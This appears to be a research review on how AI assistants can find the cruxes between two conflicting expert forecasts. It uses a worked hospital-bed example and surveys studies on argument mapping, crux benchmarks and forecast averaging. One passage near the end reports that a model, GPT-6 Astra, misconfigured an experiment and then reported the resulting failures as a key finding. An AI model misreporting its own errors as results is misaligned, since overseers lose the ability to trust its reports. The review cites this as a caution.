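For the 500 beds to be enough, f must be at least 75% with Expert A's other inputs (an attack rate of 12.5%) and at least 21% with Expert B's (17.9%). So by these calculations, there will be enough beds on either expert's figures if fewer than 20% of the early cases had last winter's virus, and a shortage on either if more than 44% had it.

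Expert B's last premise is probably false. Immune people don't pass the virus on, so everyone else in the city would meet fewer infectious people than the townspeople did. If B is right about immunity, the attack rate should be lower than 10%. Correcting the mistake would change B's number but strengthen B's conclusion. The same mistake makes the thresholds above lean towards predicting a shortage.

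### Causal diagrams and Bayesian networks

Argument maps are easy to confuse with causal diagrams, which also use boxes and arrows. An arrow in an argument map runs from a reason to the claim it supports, while an arrow in a causal diagram runs from one thing to another that it helps cause. The two arrows can point in opposite directions. For example, full hospital wards in the town are a reason to believe that the virus is spreading there, but the spread of the virus fills the wards.

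A Bayesian network connects variables with arrows that never form a loop. The arrows often follow causes but don't have to. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A forecaster can use the network to calculate how a change in one belief should affect the others. An argument map doesn't allow this calculation, but it can include moral claims, such as Stern's view that later generations count in full, which are hard to turn into events with probabilities.

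The survey figures that the two experts shared earlier show how a premise from the map can go into a network. As before, U is a shortage and Q an attack rate above 15%, and both experts give U a 90% chance with Q and 20% without it. Let I be the event that last winter's illness gives strong protection, and suppose they also agree that Q has a 10% chance if I is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Then

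P(U given I) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

P(U given not I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

Expert A's overall forecast of 76% now implies a 12.5% chance of strong protection, and Expert B's 34% implies 87.5%. The experts could agree on every other number in the network and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Whether drawing maps improves reasoning

Cullen and colleagues taught argument mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton between 2013 and 2017, in 12-week seminars of 15 students each. The students mapped passages from philosophy papers and got detailed feedback every week. They took the logical reasoning part of the American law school admission test before and after, as did 56 first-year students who had not taken the seminar. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which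 students had taken the seminar also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a lecture course, and the seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher.

These are large effects for teaching, but the study doesn't show that the maps caused them. Students were not randomly assigned, although many in the comparison group had wanted a place in the seminar. The seminar group also started with lower scores, and adjusting for that reduces its advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. Most importantly, the comparison group did not receive equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. Seminar students spent five and a half hours a week just on problem sets, and that much practice with feedback might have worked nearly as well using prose instead of maps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that other recent studies of mapping found only slight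 gains on the same test.

Ricco (2025) finds compelling evidence in *Argumentative Reasoning* that people who are good at such reasoning, with or without training, tend to do better academically. But a user who asks about two forecasts will read a map that an assistant has drawn rather than spend a semester learning to draw one. The Princeton results come from students who drew their own maps, so they may not apply to this user.

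### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have used structured reasoning for decades, and researchers have tested one of their methods, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in experiments. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence for them, then checks whether the conclusion would change under a different interpretation of a few critical pieces of evidence.

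In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use that method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. According to probability theory, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

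| | Used the method | Worked as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method got analysts to test their assumptions, which is why an assistant might use it, but it didn't make them more accurate. It has no step for base rates, such as the sizes of the tribes, and most of the analysts who used it ignored base rates. Only five of the 25 followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, and its defenders could blame the result on that. But the rule throws away useful information, so the others may have been right to ignore it.

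Later results have been no better. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which informants of varying reliability described a graffiti suspect. Participants who used the method gave probabilities no more consistent than those of participants who used no method. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which users of the method rated two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. That mistake is easy to miss in a table with one row per clue, but people might notice it in an argument map that brackets linked premises.

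Some weaker evidence supports the method. In a preliminary review of a small sample of American intelligence reports, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that those using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, though some left key assumptions unclear. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) argues that agencies teach these techniques very differently and that research often overlooks these differences. Some supporters also expect the method to help analysts see where they disagree, which is its most relevant use for two conflicting forecasts, but Dhami and colleagues found little evidence that it does.

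One version of the method resembles argument mapping. It asks users for their conclusions and underlying premises, and adds questions that test the argument. In a study of 20 students, those who used this version made their assumptions more explicit than those who used the original method. It is unknown whether it would make anyone more accurate.

### How well language models ask about missing premises

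An assistant can look for an unstated premise by asking what would make an argument fail. Theorists of argument have compiled lists of such critical questions for common kinds of reasoning. For an argument by analogy, such as Expert A's step from the town to the city, a standard question is whether the two cases differ in a way that matters. A good assistant would make that question specific and ask whether last winter's virus left people in the city protected.

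*Critical Questions Generation* (2024) turned this into a test for language models. The models of the time struggled to produce valid questions, but they also added many about evidence, consequences and definitions that the standard lists lacked. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provided a larger collection of arguments and questions, with each question labelled useful, unhelpful or invalid. It tested 11 models without giving them examples and found substantial room for improvement. Teams competed on the same problem in a shared task that year. The winning entry, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, had language models write candidate questions and then select among them. All of these models are well behind current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what an assistant can do now.

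The benchmark also has a limitation that better AI models won't fix. A question can be useful, in that its answer might weaken the argument, without affecting the forecast. For example, "How did the town count its cases?" is a fair question for both experts, but if the answer moves the town's rate from 20% to 19%, Expert A still predicts a shortage and Expert B still doesn't. An assistant has to put the possible answers into the experts' models to find out which questions could change their forecasts.

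It is also unclear how much users gain from such questions. The 2025 benchmark left that for future work. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a related idea on people predicting house prices. Its system analysed how each person's decision would change under different conditions to point out possible flaws in their argument. People over-relied on the AI less often than with ordinary decision support, but found the task more mentally demanding.

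### Criticality

A research system called *Criticality* builds its whole reply around the parts of an argument. Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) first interviewed five professionals who make or recommend business decisions, three of whom wanted to see assumptions and alternatives that chatbots left out. The system takes a question and a report, and sets out the purpose, assumptions, points of view, options and implications in turn. The user can edit each part before the system moves on. Each assumption comes with passages from the report that support or contradict it.

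Thirteen people then made two decisions from documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who didn't know which system each person had used judged the reasons written with Criticality to be better, and participants often preferred Criticality. This is promising, but the group was small, and nobody knew which decisions would turn out well, so the raters judged how well people explained them. Criticality also differed from ChatGPT in so many ways that the study can't show how much listing the assumptions contributed.

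If the report contradicts an assumption or contains too little support for it, Criticality dims the assumption, switches it off by default and leaves it out of later steps unless the user turns it back on. This is a reasonable way to keep invented claims out of a business decision, but it would cause trouble with conflicting forecasts. Expert B's forecast depends on the premise that immunity lasts. B never mentions this premise, so B's report contains no evidence for it and Criticality would probably switch it off. For a forecast, an assistant should instead put load-bearing assumptions with little support at the top.

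### Mapping the dispute over AI risk

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to map a much larger dispute, over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. It extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements, using a literature review and conversations with experts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map that starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers how AI might reach a high level of ability, how fast it might then improve, and how people might lose control. Answers to earlier questions affect the answers to later ones. For example, whether an AI system pursues goals of its own affects whether it would try to improve itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow.

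The result is closer to a Bayesian network than to an argument map, because an arrow means that learning about one question should change the estimate for another. The team planned to add experts' probabilities but found that it first had to establish what the experts meant. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* points out that asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive doesn't help if people understand the term differently or reject it. The team therefore tried asking people to sort cards with terms from the field into groups and explain their choices. At the time of writing, it had tried this only on its own members.

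So the project listed in detail what might divide the experts but didn't measure which of those things actually did. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants debate the same risk for eight weeks. They collected forecasts on far fewer questions, but could say how much of the disagreement each one explained. An assistant could combine the two approaches by using a broad map to find candidate questions and conditional forecasts to rank them.

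Drawing such maps is becoming much faster. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to extract the claims in a text and the relations between them, then add probabilities to form a Bayesian network. Meyer reports that this reduces weeks of work to minutes, though the extraction is imperfect and the validation is preliminary.

### How a map can mislead

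Large maps are hard to read. Most of the top-level boxes in the AI-risk map open into further diagrams, and few people asking a chatbot a question will work through them. When comparing two forecasts, an assistant can keep the map smaller by running the swap test first and mapping only the inputs that change the conclusion. In the bed example, it would map the reasons for the attack rate and could leave out those for the hospitalisation rate.

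A harder problem is that the person who draws the map chooses the missing premises. The premise "if these grounds are true, so is the claim" would complete any argument but add no information. More informative premises go beyond the text, and several may fit it equally well. Expert B might think that people who were ill last winter are immune, or that they will be more careful this year. Either belief would explain the 10%. Asking early cases about illness last winter would detect either effect, but an antibody test would detect only immunity. If B is available, the assistant should ask which premise B meant. Otherwise, it should label the premise as its own reading and mention the alternative.

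A tidy map may also make weak reasoning look strong. One professional interviewed by Chang and colleagues praised an early design for "making sure we don't have any blindspots or biases", which no layout can do. Experiments on showing users an AI's reasoning give some reason for caution. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved logic problems with an AI's help, and those who saw a summary of its reasoning beside the answer did no better than those who saw only the answer. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues found that the format of an AI's stated reasons had no significant effect and that users responded more to how reliable the reasons were. They still warn that badly designed explanations can lead people to trust an AI too much or too little.

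Users are more likely to notice a poor premise if they can change it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents a model's reasoning as a hierarchy of topics in which users can remove considerations, add their own and clarify assumptions. It tested this approach with 16 people. In the bed example, a user could switch off Expert B's premise about immunity and see the attack rate return to 20% and the forecast to 560 beds.

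## How well language models find cruxes

An assistant can run a swap test only on assumptions it has thought of. In the hospital-bed example, neither report mentioned the experts' disagreement about immunity, so the assistant had to identify it on its own. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well language models do this. The results so far suggest that a model's first list of cruxes needs checking before a user relies on it.

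### Scoring cruxes by how far a market moves

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models using prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. The researchers took 293 questions from the market site Polymarket, such as whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. For each, a model read up to ten news articles from before a chosen date and proposed a yes-or-no question that should have an answer within the next 30 days. Another model then searched later news for the answer and the time it became known. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with both the answer and the time in 92.6% of cases.

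The score depends on how far the market moved when the answer came. If the average price was p over the 24 hours before and p′ over the 24 hours after, the crux scores

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This measure is zero if the market price doesn't move, and it grows with the size of the move. It is meant to estimate the value of information, but that value depends on what would happen after each possible answer, and the market shows only what happened after one of them.

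Expert A's survey figures show why one answer can be enough on average. A's 76% chance of a shortage would become 90% after a high result, which A thought 80% likely, or 20% after a low one. The scores would be

High result: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.76) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.24) = 0.093 bits

Low result: 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.76) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.24) = 1.004 bits

Average: 0.8 × 0.093 + 0.2 × 1.004 = 0.28 bits

The average, 0.28, equals the value of information calculated for A earlier. But the survey happens only once, so an observer would record either 0.093 or 1.004. Over many cruxes, answers occur roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so the average score becomes a fair estimate of the average value, as long as prices don't drift in a predictable direction. Polymarket's prices met that condition to within about one percentage point. The method therefore works for comparing models, but not for judging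 whether a particular question is a good crux.

| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | Average price move (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
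| A random hour | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| The best hour in hindsight | 0.129 | 13.1 |

The "random hour" row gives the expected score of a crux whose answer arrives at a random time. Only the top three models beat it by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues did not correct their tests for the number of models they compared. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the market moved only 0.8 points more than at a random hour. The last row uses the hour with the largest move in each period, which no model could be expected to match because some of those moves were surprises or noise.

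All eight models are now well behind the best ones, because the researchers had to use models that were unlikely to know how the questions turned out. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so current models may well do better. The order of the models is less certain than that correlation suggests. The fall in entropy after each answer has the same long-run average as the score above, but by that measure GPT-3.5 Turbo comes fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth. Dai and colleagues have a good reason to prefer their own measure, which is usually less noisy when prices move little, but 293 questions still seem too few to rank the models in the middle of the table.

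### How wording decides the score

On October 25, French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects in the Louvre theft, and the market probability that some of the jewels would be returned rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.6's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. It scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after the market probability had already moved. The two questions would have been almost equally useful to someone deciding what to watch for.

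Differences like this are common. Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both include a numerical threshold, 84% have different thresholds. The threshold matters for the two bed forecasts too. Experts A and B expect 20% and 10% of the city to catch the virus, so whether more than 15% will catch it is a crux. If the assistant asks about 25% instead, both experts will probably say no, and learning the answer will do little to show which of them is right.

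Also, a question's content affects its score only by determining when the answer arrives. One market was about whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's question was whether the group or its label would announce formal talks about restarting its activities. Llama 3.3's was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. The same announcement in November answered both questions, so each scored 0.50 bits, even though the second was so vague that almost any statement would have counted.

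A question also gets little credit if the event it asks about doesn't happen. About 64% of the cruxes ended in "no" because the event had not occurred by the deadline, and such answers tend to move prices very little. This puts a crux like "will any early patient have had last winter's virus?" at a disadvantage, even though experts could learn a great deal before any deadline from a long run of patients who hadn't had it.

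Writing answerable questions seems to be easier for language models than choosing informative ones. In CruxBench, the model that looked up the answers could settle between 86% and 95% of each model's questions, including 94% of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The better models stood out by choosing more informative questions. Adler, who writes forecasting questions professionally, would probably apply a stricter standard for what counts as answerable. Adler's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025) describes asking four leading chatbots for forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. One question set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without saying how to measure them, and others would have had no answer until long after the fighting ended.

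### Whether the cruxes help other forecasters

Dai and colleagues also had three other models forecast each market question, first without a crux and then with a crux and its eventual answer. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176, and cruxes from every other model tested improved it at least a little. Real users don't have these answers when they forecast, so the result shows the value of knowing a crux's answer rather than of seeing only the question.

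Market scores overstated how much GPT-5.4's cruxes helped. Many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a price without being strong evidence about the outcome. For the two bed forecasts, an assistant should probably suggest the blood survey ahead of a question about what the health minister will say.

A further check found only a weak link between the answers to the cruxes and the answers to the market questions. Across all eight models, the answer to the crux was "yes" in 32% of cases where the market question ended in "yes" and in 30% of cases where it ended in "no". The difference was 11 or 12 points for the three strongest models, but it was not statistically significant for any one of them. The link may look weak partly because the calculation treats a "yes" to the crux as pointing towards a "yes" on the market question. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether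 NewJeans would appeal a court ruling in their dispute with their label, and an appeal would presumably have made a performance less likely.

### Whether a model can predict where its own forecasts will differ

A language model can give different answers when it repeats a task, and researchers call each complete run a rollout. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to look for cruxes, which it defines as questions on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. If every rollout assumes that an airline has enough cash, then whether it has enough isn't a crux, however important cash is to the airline.

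They collected forecasts of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all made before anyone knew the results. Each game had nine rollouts. The researchers had commissioned three scouting reports on every team, and each rollout read a different pair of reports, one for each team. Each Metaculus event had 29 or 30 rollouts that did their own web searches. The researchers then obtained cruxes in three ways:

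- **In advance.** A model predicted the cruxes without seeing any rollout. For basketball it read all the scouting reports, but for Metaculus it saw only the question.
- **From one rollout.** A model read a single forecast and listed the premises it depended on.
- **From many rollouts.** A model compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which each pair took different sides. Nine rollouts make 36 pairs.

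For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux predicted in advance was whether free throws would decide the game. Comparing rollouts produced another crux, which was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare two lists, the researchers drew 25 cruxes from each and pooled them. A small model scored every pair of cruxes on whether settling one would also settle the other. A clustering program started with each crux as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. It then chose the grouping that stayed the same over the widest range of similarity. The overlap is the share of groups in that grouping that contain cruxes from both lists.

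The raw overlap is hard to interpret because a group with only one crux can never contain both lists, even if the lists are equally good. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that said which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes in each list, a group of c cruxes then contains both labels with probability

1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. That gives 0% for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 77% for a group of three. Averaged over all the groups, it gives the overlap to expect if the two lists were interchangeable.

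| | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted in advance: overlap with many rollouts | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| Same, with labels shuffled | 39.2% | 70.9% |
| From one rollout: overlap with many rollouts | 18.8% | 48.5% |
| Same, with labels shuffled | 25.1% | 44.0% |

The cruxes predicted in advance fell short of the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. They were recognisably different from the questions that actually divided the forecasts, though many look like sensible questions about the game. Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle, which could wrongly suggest that the predictions were worse than random guesses.

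One reason is that the predictions were vaguer. Only 32% of the basketball cruxes predicted in advance stated a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91% of those from many rollouts. When the model was asked for specific values, 97% of its predictions included one, and the overlap was 16.4 points below the shuffled figure instead of 24.7. But the overlap stayed at about 17%, so the model's questions became more precise but no closer to the ones that mattered to its forecasts.

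Reading one finished forecast helped a lot. For Metaculus events, the score for cruxes from a single rollout was statistically indistinguishable from the shuffled figure. For basketball, it was still slightly lower, and the single-rollout cruxes matched only 28.6% of the cruxes from many rollouts, compared with 37.8% after shuffling. The two kinds of rows in the table are not directly comparable, because before scoring the single-rollout list, the researchers removed any crux that came from a pair including the chosen rollout.

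### How far to trust these results

Most of the models in the study by Reber and colleagues were small. GPT-5.4 nano did every job in the main basketball test, and the gap also appeared with three open-weight models. Larger models might predict their cruxes better. In the Metaculus test, the predictor also lacked the news that the rollouts had found. For example, the rollouts on whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy cited the restructuring of its competitor Spirit. A model that had seen only the question could have known about the restructuring only from its training.

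The study's method for matching cruxes is weaker. The researchers chose the matching instructions by comparing the results with another language model's judgements of 2,000 pairs, not with people's. That model found only 34 matches, and only three of them paired a predicted crux with one from the rollouts, so nobody knows how accurate the matching is on the pairs that determine the overlap. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because it held under three definitions of a match and when the researchers rewrote the cruxes to be vaguer.

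The overlap measure also counts every crux equally, so a model that found the one question that decides the forecast but missed twenty trivial ones would still have low overlap. Some of the basketball cruxes may well be trivial, since two rollouts can differ over a past statistic just because only one of them read a report that mentioned it. Reber and colleagues suggest weighting each crux by its value of information, and note that only a study with people could show whether the cruxes help anyone decide.

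### Why neither test matches the user's request

CruxBench measures whether a model can name an event that will soon change a crowd's beliefs. A market on the bed shortage might jump when the mayor announces a temporary ward, but that wouldn't explain why Expert A and Expert B disagree. A question that changes a crowd's beliefs may not separate two people's views, for the same reason that a question can have value of information without value of discrimination.

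Comparing rollouts shows where a model's own runs disagree. If nine runs of an assistant all accept Expert A's hospitalisation rate of 1%, the rate wouldn't count as a crux for the assistant, even though the experts disagree about it. The runs might also split over whether 500 beds will be free, which both experts accept. That split would be worth telling the user about, but as a doubt about a shared assumption, not as a crux between the experts.

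The user's request is easier in one way, because the assistant has both forecasts and can compare them directly, just as the extracting model compared two rollouts. But Reber and colleagues used the extracting model's comparisons to produce the list against which they judged the other methods, so their study can't show how accurate those comparisons are.

### Finding disagreements between real speakers

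Talk to the City is a tool that uses language models to summarise what many people have said about a topic. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for disagreements among them. For each subtopic, a language model reads every speaker's claims, writes a statement that should split the speakers as evenly as possible, and classifies each speaker as agreeing or disagreeing with it. The prototype then gives a pair of statements a high score if many speakers agree with one and disagree with the other.

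A trial on up to ten essays about the future of AI produced some near-duplicate statements. It also recorded the researcher Katja Grace as believing that work on making AI more capable is crucial for making it safe, when she had only listed that as an opinion other people hold. Expert forecasts often describe the opposing view before rejecting it, so an assistant could easily make the same mistake and should check each claim against the passage it came from.

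An even split is also a poor test for a crux, because a statement can divide people evenly by restating their dispute. One statement the prototype found was that AI's potential benefits outweigh its existential risks, which is close to being the whole dispute. In the bed forecasts, the two experts would split on "the city will run out of beds", but the user already knows they disagree about that.

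In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. Two models worked on each passage separately, and a third combined their results. The models split every argument into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. In 76% of the arguments, they also filled in premises that the speaker had left out. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

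The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met. They counted a disagreement as a root if settling another one wouldn't make it disappear. They found seven disagreements between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers of AI are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled. Three were roots, including whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and the other four all depended on that question.

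This distinction could help an assistant. In the two bed forecasts, immunity is the root, because settling it would probably settle the attack rate too.

On existential risk, current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots. Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two thirds of the roots. So what speakers talked about most was again a poor guide to where they disagreed. Koçak and colleagues also found that many opposing views didn't contradict each other. On AI's effect on human relationships, only 26% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions did. An assistant should check whether two views contradict each other before it looks for a crux.

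This study comes closest to the user's request because it works from the words of outside experts. However, the reviewers checked the extraction of arguments, while the choice of roots still depends on language models predicting what would follow if two people settled a point. The method also doesn't show how much each root matters. LeCun and Yampolskiy might agree on one of their three roots and hardly change their conclusions, as happened with most of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

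### Comparing several analyses before naming a crux

Newer models can still misjudge what their own results show. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a misjudged result from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. These tasks didn't involve cruxes, but an assistant that makes an error when rebuilding Expert B's model could similarly report that error as the reason the experts disagree.

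Checking against the published forecast should catch many such errors, but it won't reveal a premise that the assistant has overlooked. To find overlooked premises, the assistant can analyse the two forecasts several times independently and merge the lists. In the basketball test, five of the nine rollouts yielded 61% of the distinct cruxes in the combined list from all nine, and seven yielded 83%. The runs don't need to be compared in pairs. When Reber and colleagues extracted cruxes from each forecast separately and pooled them, the result overlapped with the pairwise list by 28.2%, close to the shuffled figure of 30.8%.

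If each run has a one-in-four chance of finding Expert B's premise about immunity, the chance that at least one of nine independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.75⁹, or 92%. But runs of the same model share its tendencies, as the agents that analysed trading data did, so it makes sense to use more than one model and to give some runs different background sources.

The number of runs that mention an assumption doesn't show how much it matters. All nine runs might list the hospitalisation rate because both reports discuss it at length, while only two mention immunity. In the swap test, swapping the hospitalisation rate changed neither expert's conclusion, but removing the immunity premise reverses Expert B's, so the assistant should tell the user about immunity.

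## Verdict, balance or conditional answer

Once an assistant has found Expert B's premise about immunity, it still has to decide what to tell the user, who asked which expert is right and may not want to hear about last winter's virus. The case for leading with the assumption instead of a verdict has four premises:

1. The user can't judge the bare conclusions, which here are "shortage" and "no shortage".
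2. A few assumptions explain much of the gap between the forecasts.
3. The assistant can find those assumptions.
4. Someone can judge them better than the user can judge the conclusions.

Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, defends a similar view for decisions where results arrive late and mistakes are hard to undo. Jain argues that fluent recommendations hide the premises an action depends on and leave the user to find and check them. Jain reports no experiments, so the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

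### Judging the experts instead of their forecasts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records. Only the arguments require much grasp of the subject. A user who will never follow an epidemic model can still learn that one forecaster has been wrong four times in a row, or works for the company that leases temporary wards. Users can therefore often assess a conclusion by judging who offers it, and the assistant should help them do that before it starts on assumptions.

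The opinions of other experts are easy to overcount. Suppose an independent epidemiologist sides with the correct forecast 70% of the time. If one sides with Expert A, the odds that A is right rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If three do so independently, the odds rise by a factor of about 13. But if two of the three would follow the third whatever the third said, the factor is still about 2.3, because, as Goldman points out, such followers add no evidence. A user reading the news can't easily tell whether all three studied the data or two of them simply trusted the third.

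In the hospital-bed example, both experts have good credentials and neither has a track record on this virus, so the outside evidence is about even. People who ask an assistant about competing forecasts are probably often in this position, since someone who already knew that one forecaster was a crank would have less reason to ask.

### How much of the gap one assumption explains

In the invented example, the attack rate accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the bed forecasts. But in the real dispute over AI risk, the best question the Forecasting Research Institute tested would close about 5% of the gap. In Breznau's study of 73 research teams, most of the variation between teams had no identifiable cause.

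An assistant should measure how much of the disagreement each assumption explains before it decides how to open its reply. If twenty small differences each explain a little, it should not open with any one of them, and an average of the forecasts is a good answer because some of the small errors will probably cancel. The average is much less informative when the disagreement comes down to one either-or question, because it may describe a situation that neither answer would produce.

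### The cost of naming the wrong crux

Language models are not yet reliable at finding cruxes, as Reber and colleagues found when they had a model predict the questions that would divide its own forecasts. A wrong crux may also do more harm than a wrong verdict such as "Expert B is right", which people know they are taking on the assistant's word. If the assistant wrongly tells them "it depends on the hospitalisation rate", they may spend a week measuring that rate and believe they have checked the answer for themselves.

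Probabilities limit the damage when an assistant misses an assumption, because they leave room for everything else that could affect the outcome. In the bed example, the chance of a shortage is 27% if last winter's virus gives strong protection and 83% if it doesn't, rather than 0% and 100%. An assistant that doubts its list of assumptions should move both figures closer to its overall estimate.

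Listing every doubtful assumption wouldn't help either. Jain proposes that the assistant raise a premise only when reversing it would change what the user should do and settling it is worth the user's time. The assistant would then show the user the premise, the evidence against it, what would change if it were false, and one or two ways to proceed, such as a test or a safer option.

### Finding someone who can judge the assumption

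A user may be no more able to check an assumption than the conclusion it supports. Someone who can't tell whether a city will run out of hospital beds probably can't tell whether 20% of its residents will catch the virus. Goldman calls statements a novice can't check esoteric and those a novice can check exoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day.

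This suggests that an assistant should trace a disagreement until it reaches a claim that somebody can check in time. Nobody can observe the final attack rate until the wave is over. But an immunologist could say something useful now about whether last winter's virus protects people, without knowing anything about the city's beds, and a clerk can find out by phone how many of the first patients had that virus.

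Some disputes have no crux that the user can judge. If two experts disagree about what AI will do over the next century, naming the crux may only give the user another question they can't answer. The assistant's own probability is then more useful to them. Users can also overestimate their ability to judge a crux. Someone who has never caught the same cold twice may decide that immunity obviously lasts, so the assistant should say what the evidence suggests about the crux as well as naming it.

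The argument therefore works for some pairs of forecasts and not for others, and an assistant has to find out which kind it has.

### The case for giving a number

The user has to act, and for that they need a probability. If a temporary ward would prevent all the harm of a shortage, it is worth opening when

chance of a shortage > cost of the ward / harm from a shortage

If a shortage would do four times as much harm as the ward costs, the user should open the ward whenever the chance of a shortage is above 25%. Experts A and B put that chance at 76% and 34% in their survey forecasts. Both figures are above 25%, so the user should open the ward whichever expert is right and doesn't need to find the crux of their disagreement.

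An average of the two forecasts is also better than it looks. For any two forecasts,

(average − truth)² = mean of the two squared errors − (half the gap between them)²

Suppose the city turns out to need 450 beds. Expert A's forecast of 800 was off by 350 and Expert B's forecast of 280 was off by 170, so their mean squared error is 75,700. Half the gap between their forecasts is 260, and subtracting its square leaves 8,100, which is the squared error of their average, since 540 beds is off by 90. The average can never have a larger squared error than the two experts have on average, and here it is closer than both experts if the true peak is anywhere between 410 and 670. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that many people expect an average to be only as accurate as a typical judge.

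However, the result depends on how the forecasts are averaged. Averaging the two forecasts gives 540 beds. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives 506. Taking the geometric mean, which suits a model that multiplies its inputs, gives 473. With 500 free beds, only the first two imply a shortage. Averaging the experts' probabilities is safer because the method makes little difference, with the ordinary mean at 55% and the average of their log-odds at 56%.

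The assistant might also forecast better than either expert. The best specialised AI systems now forecast about as well as the typical superforecaster on ForecastBench, and few city officials have access to anyone that good. But a general assistant told to forecast carefully may not match those systems.

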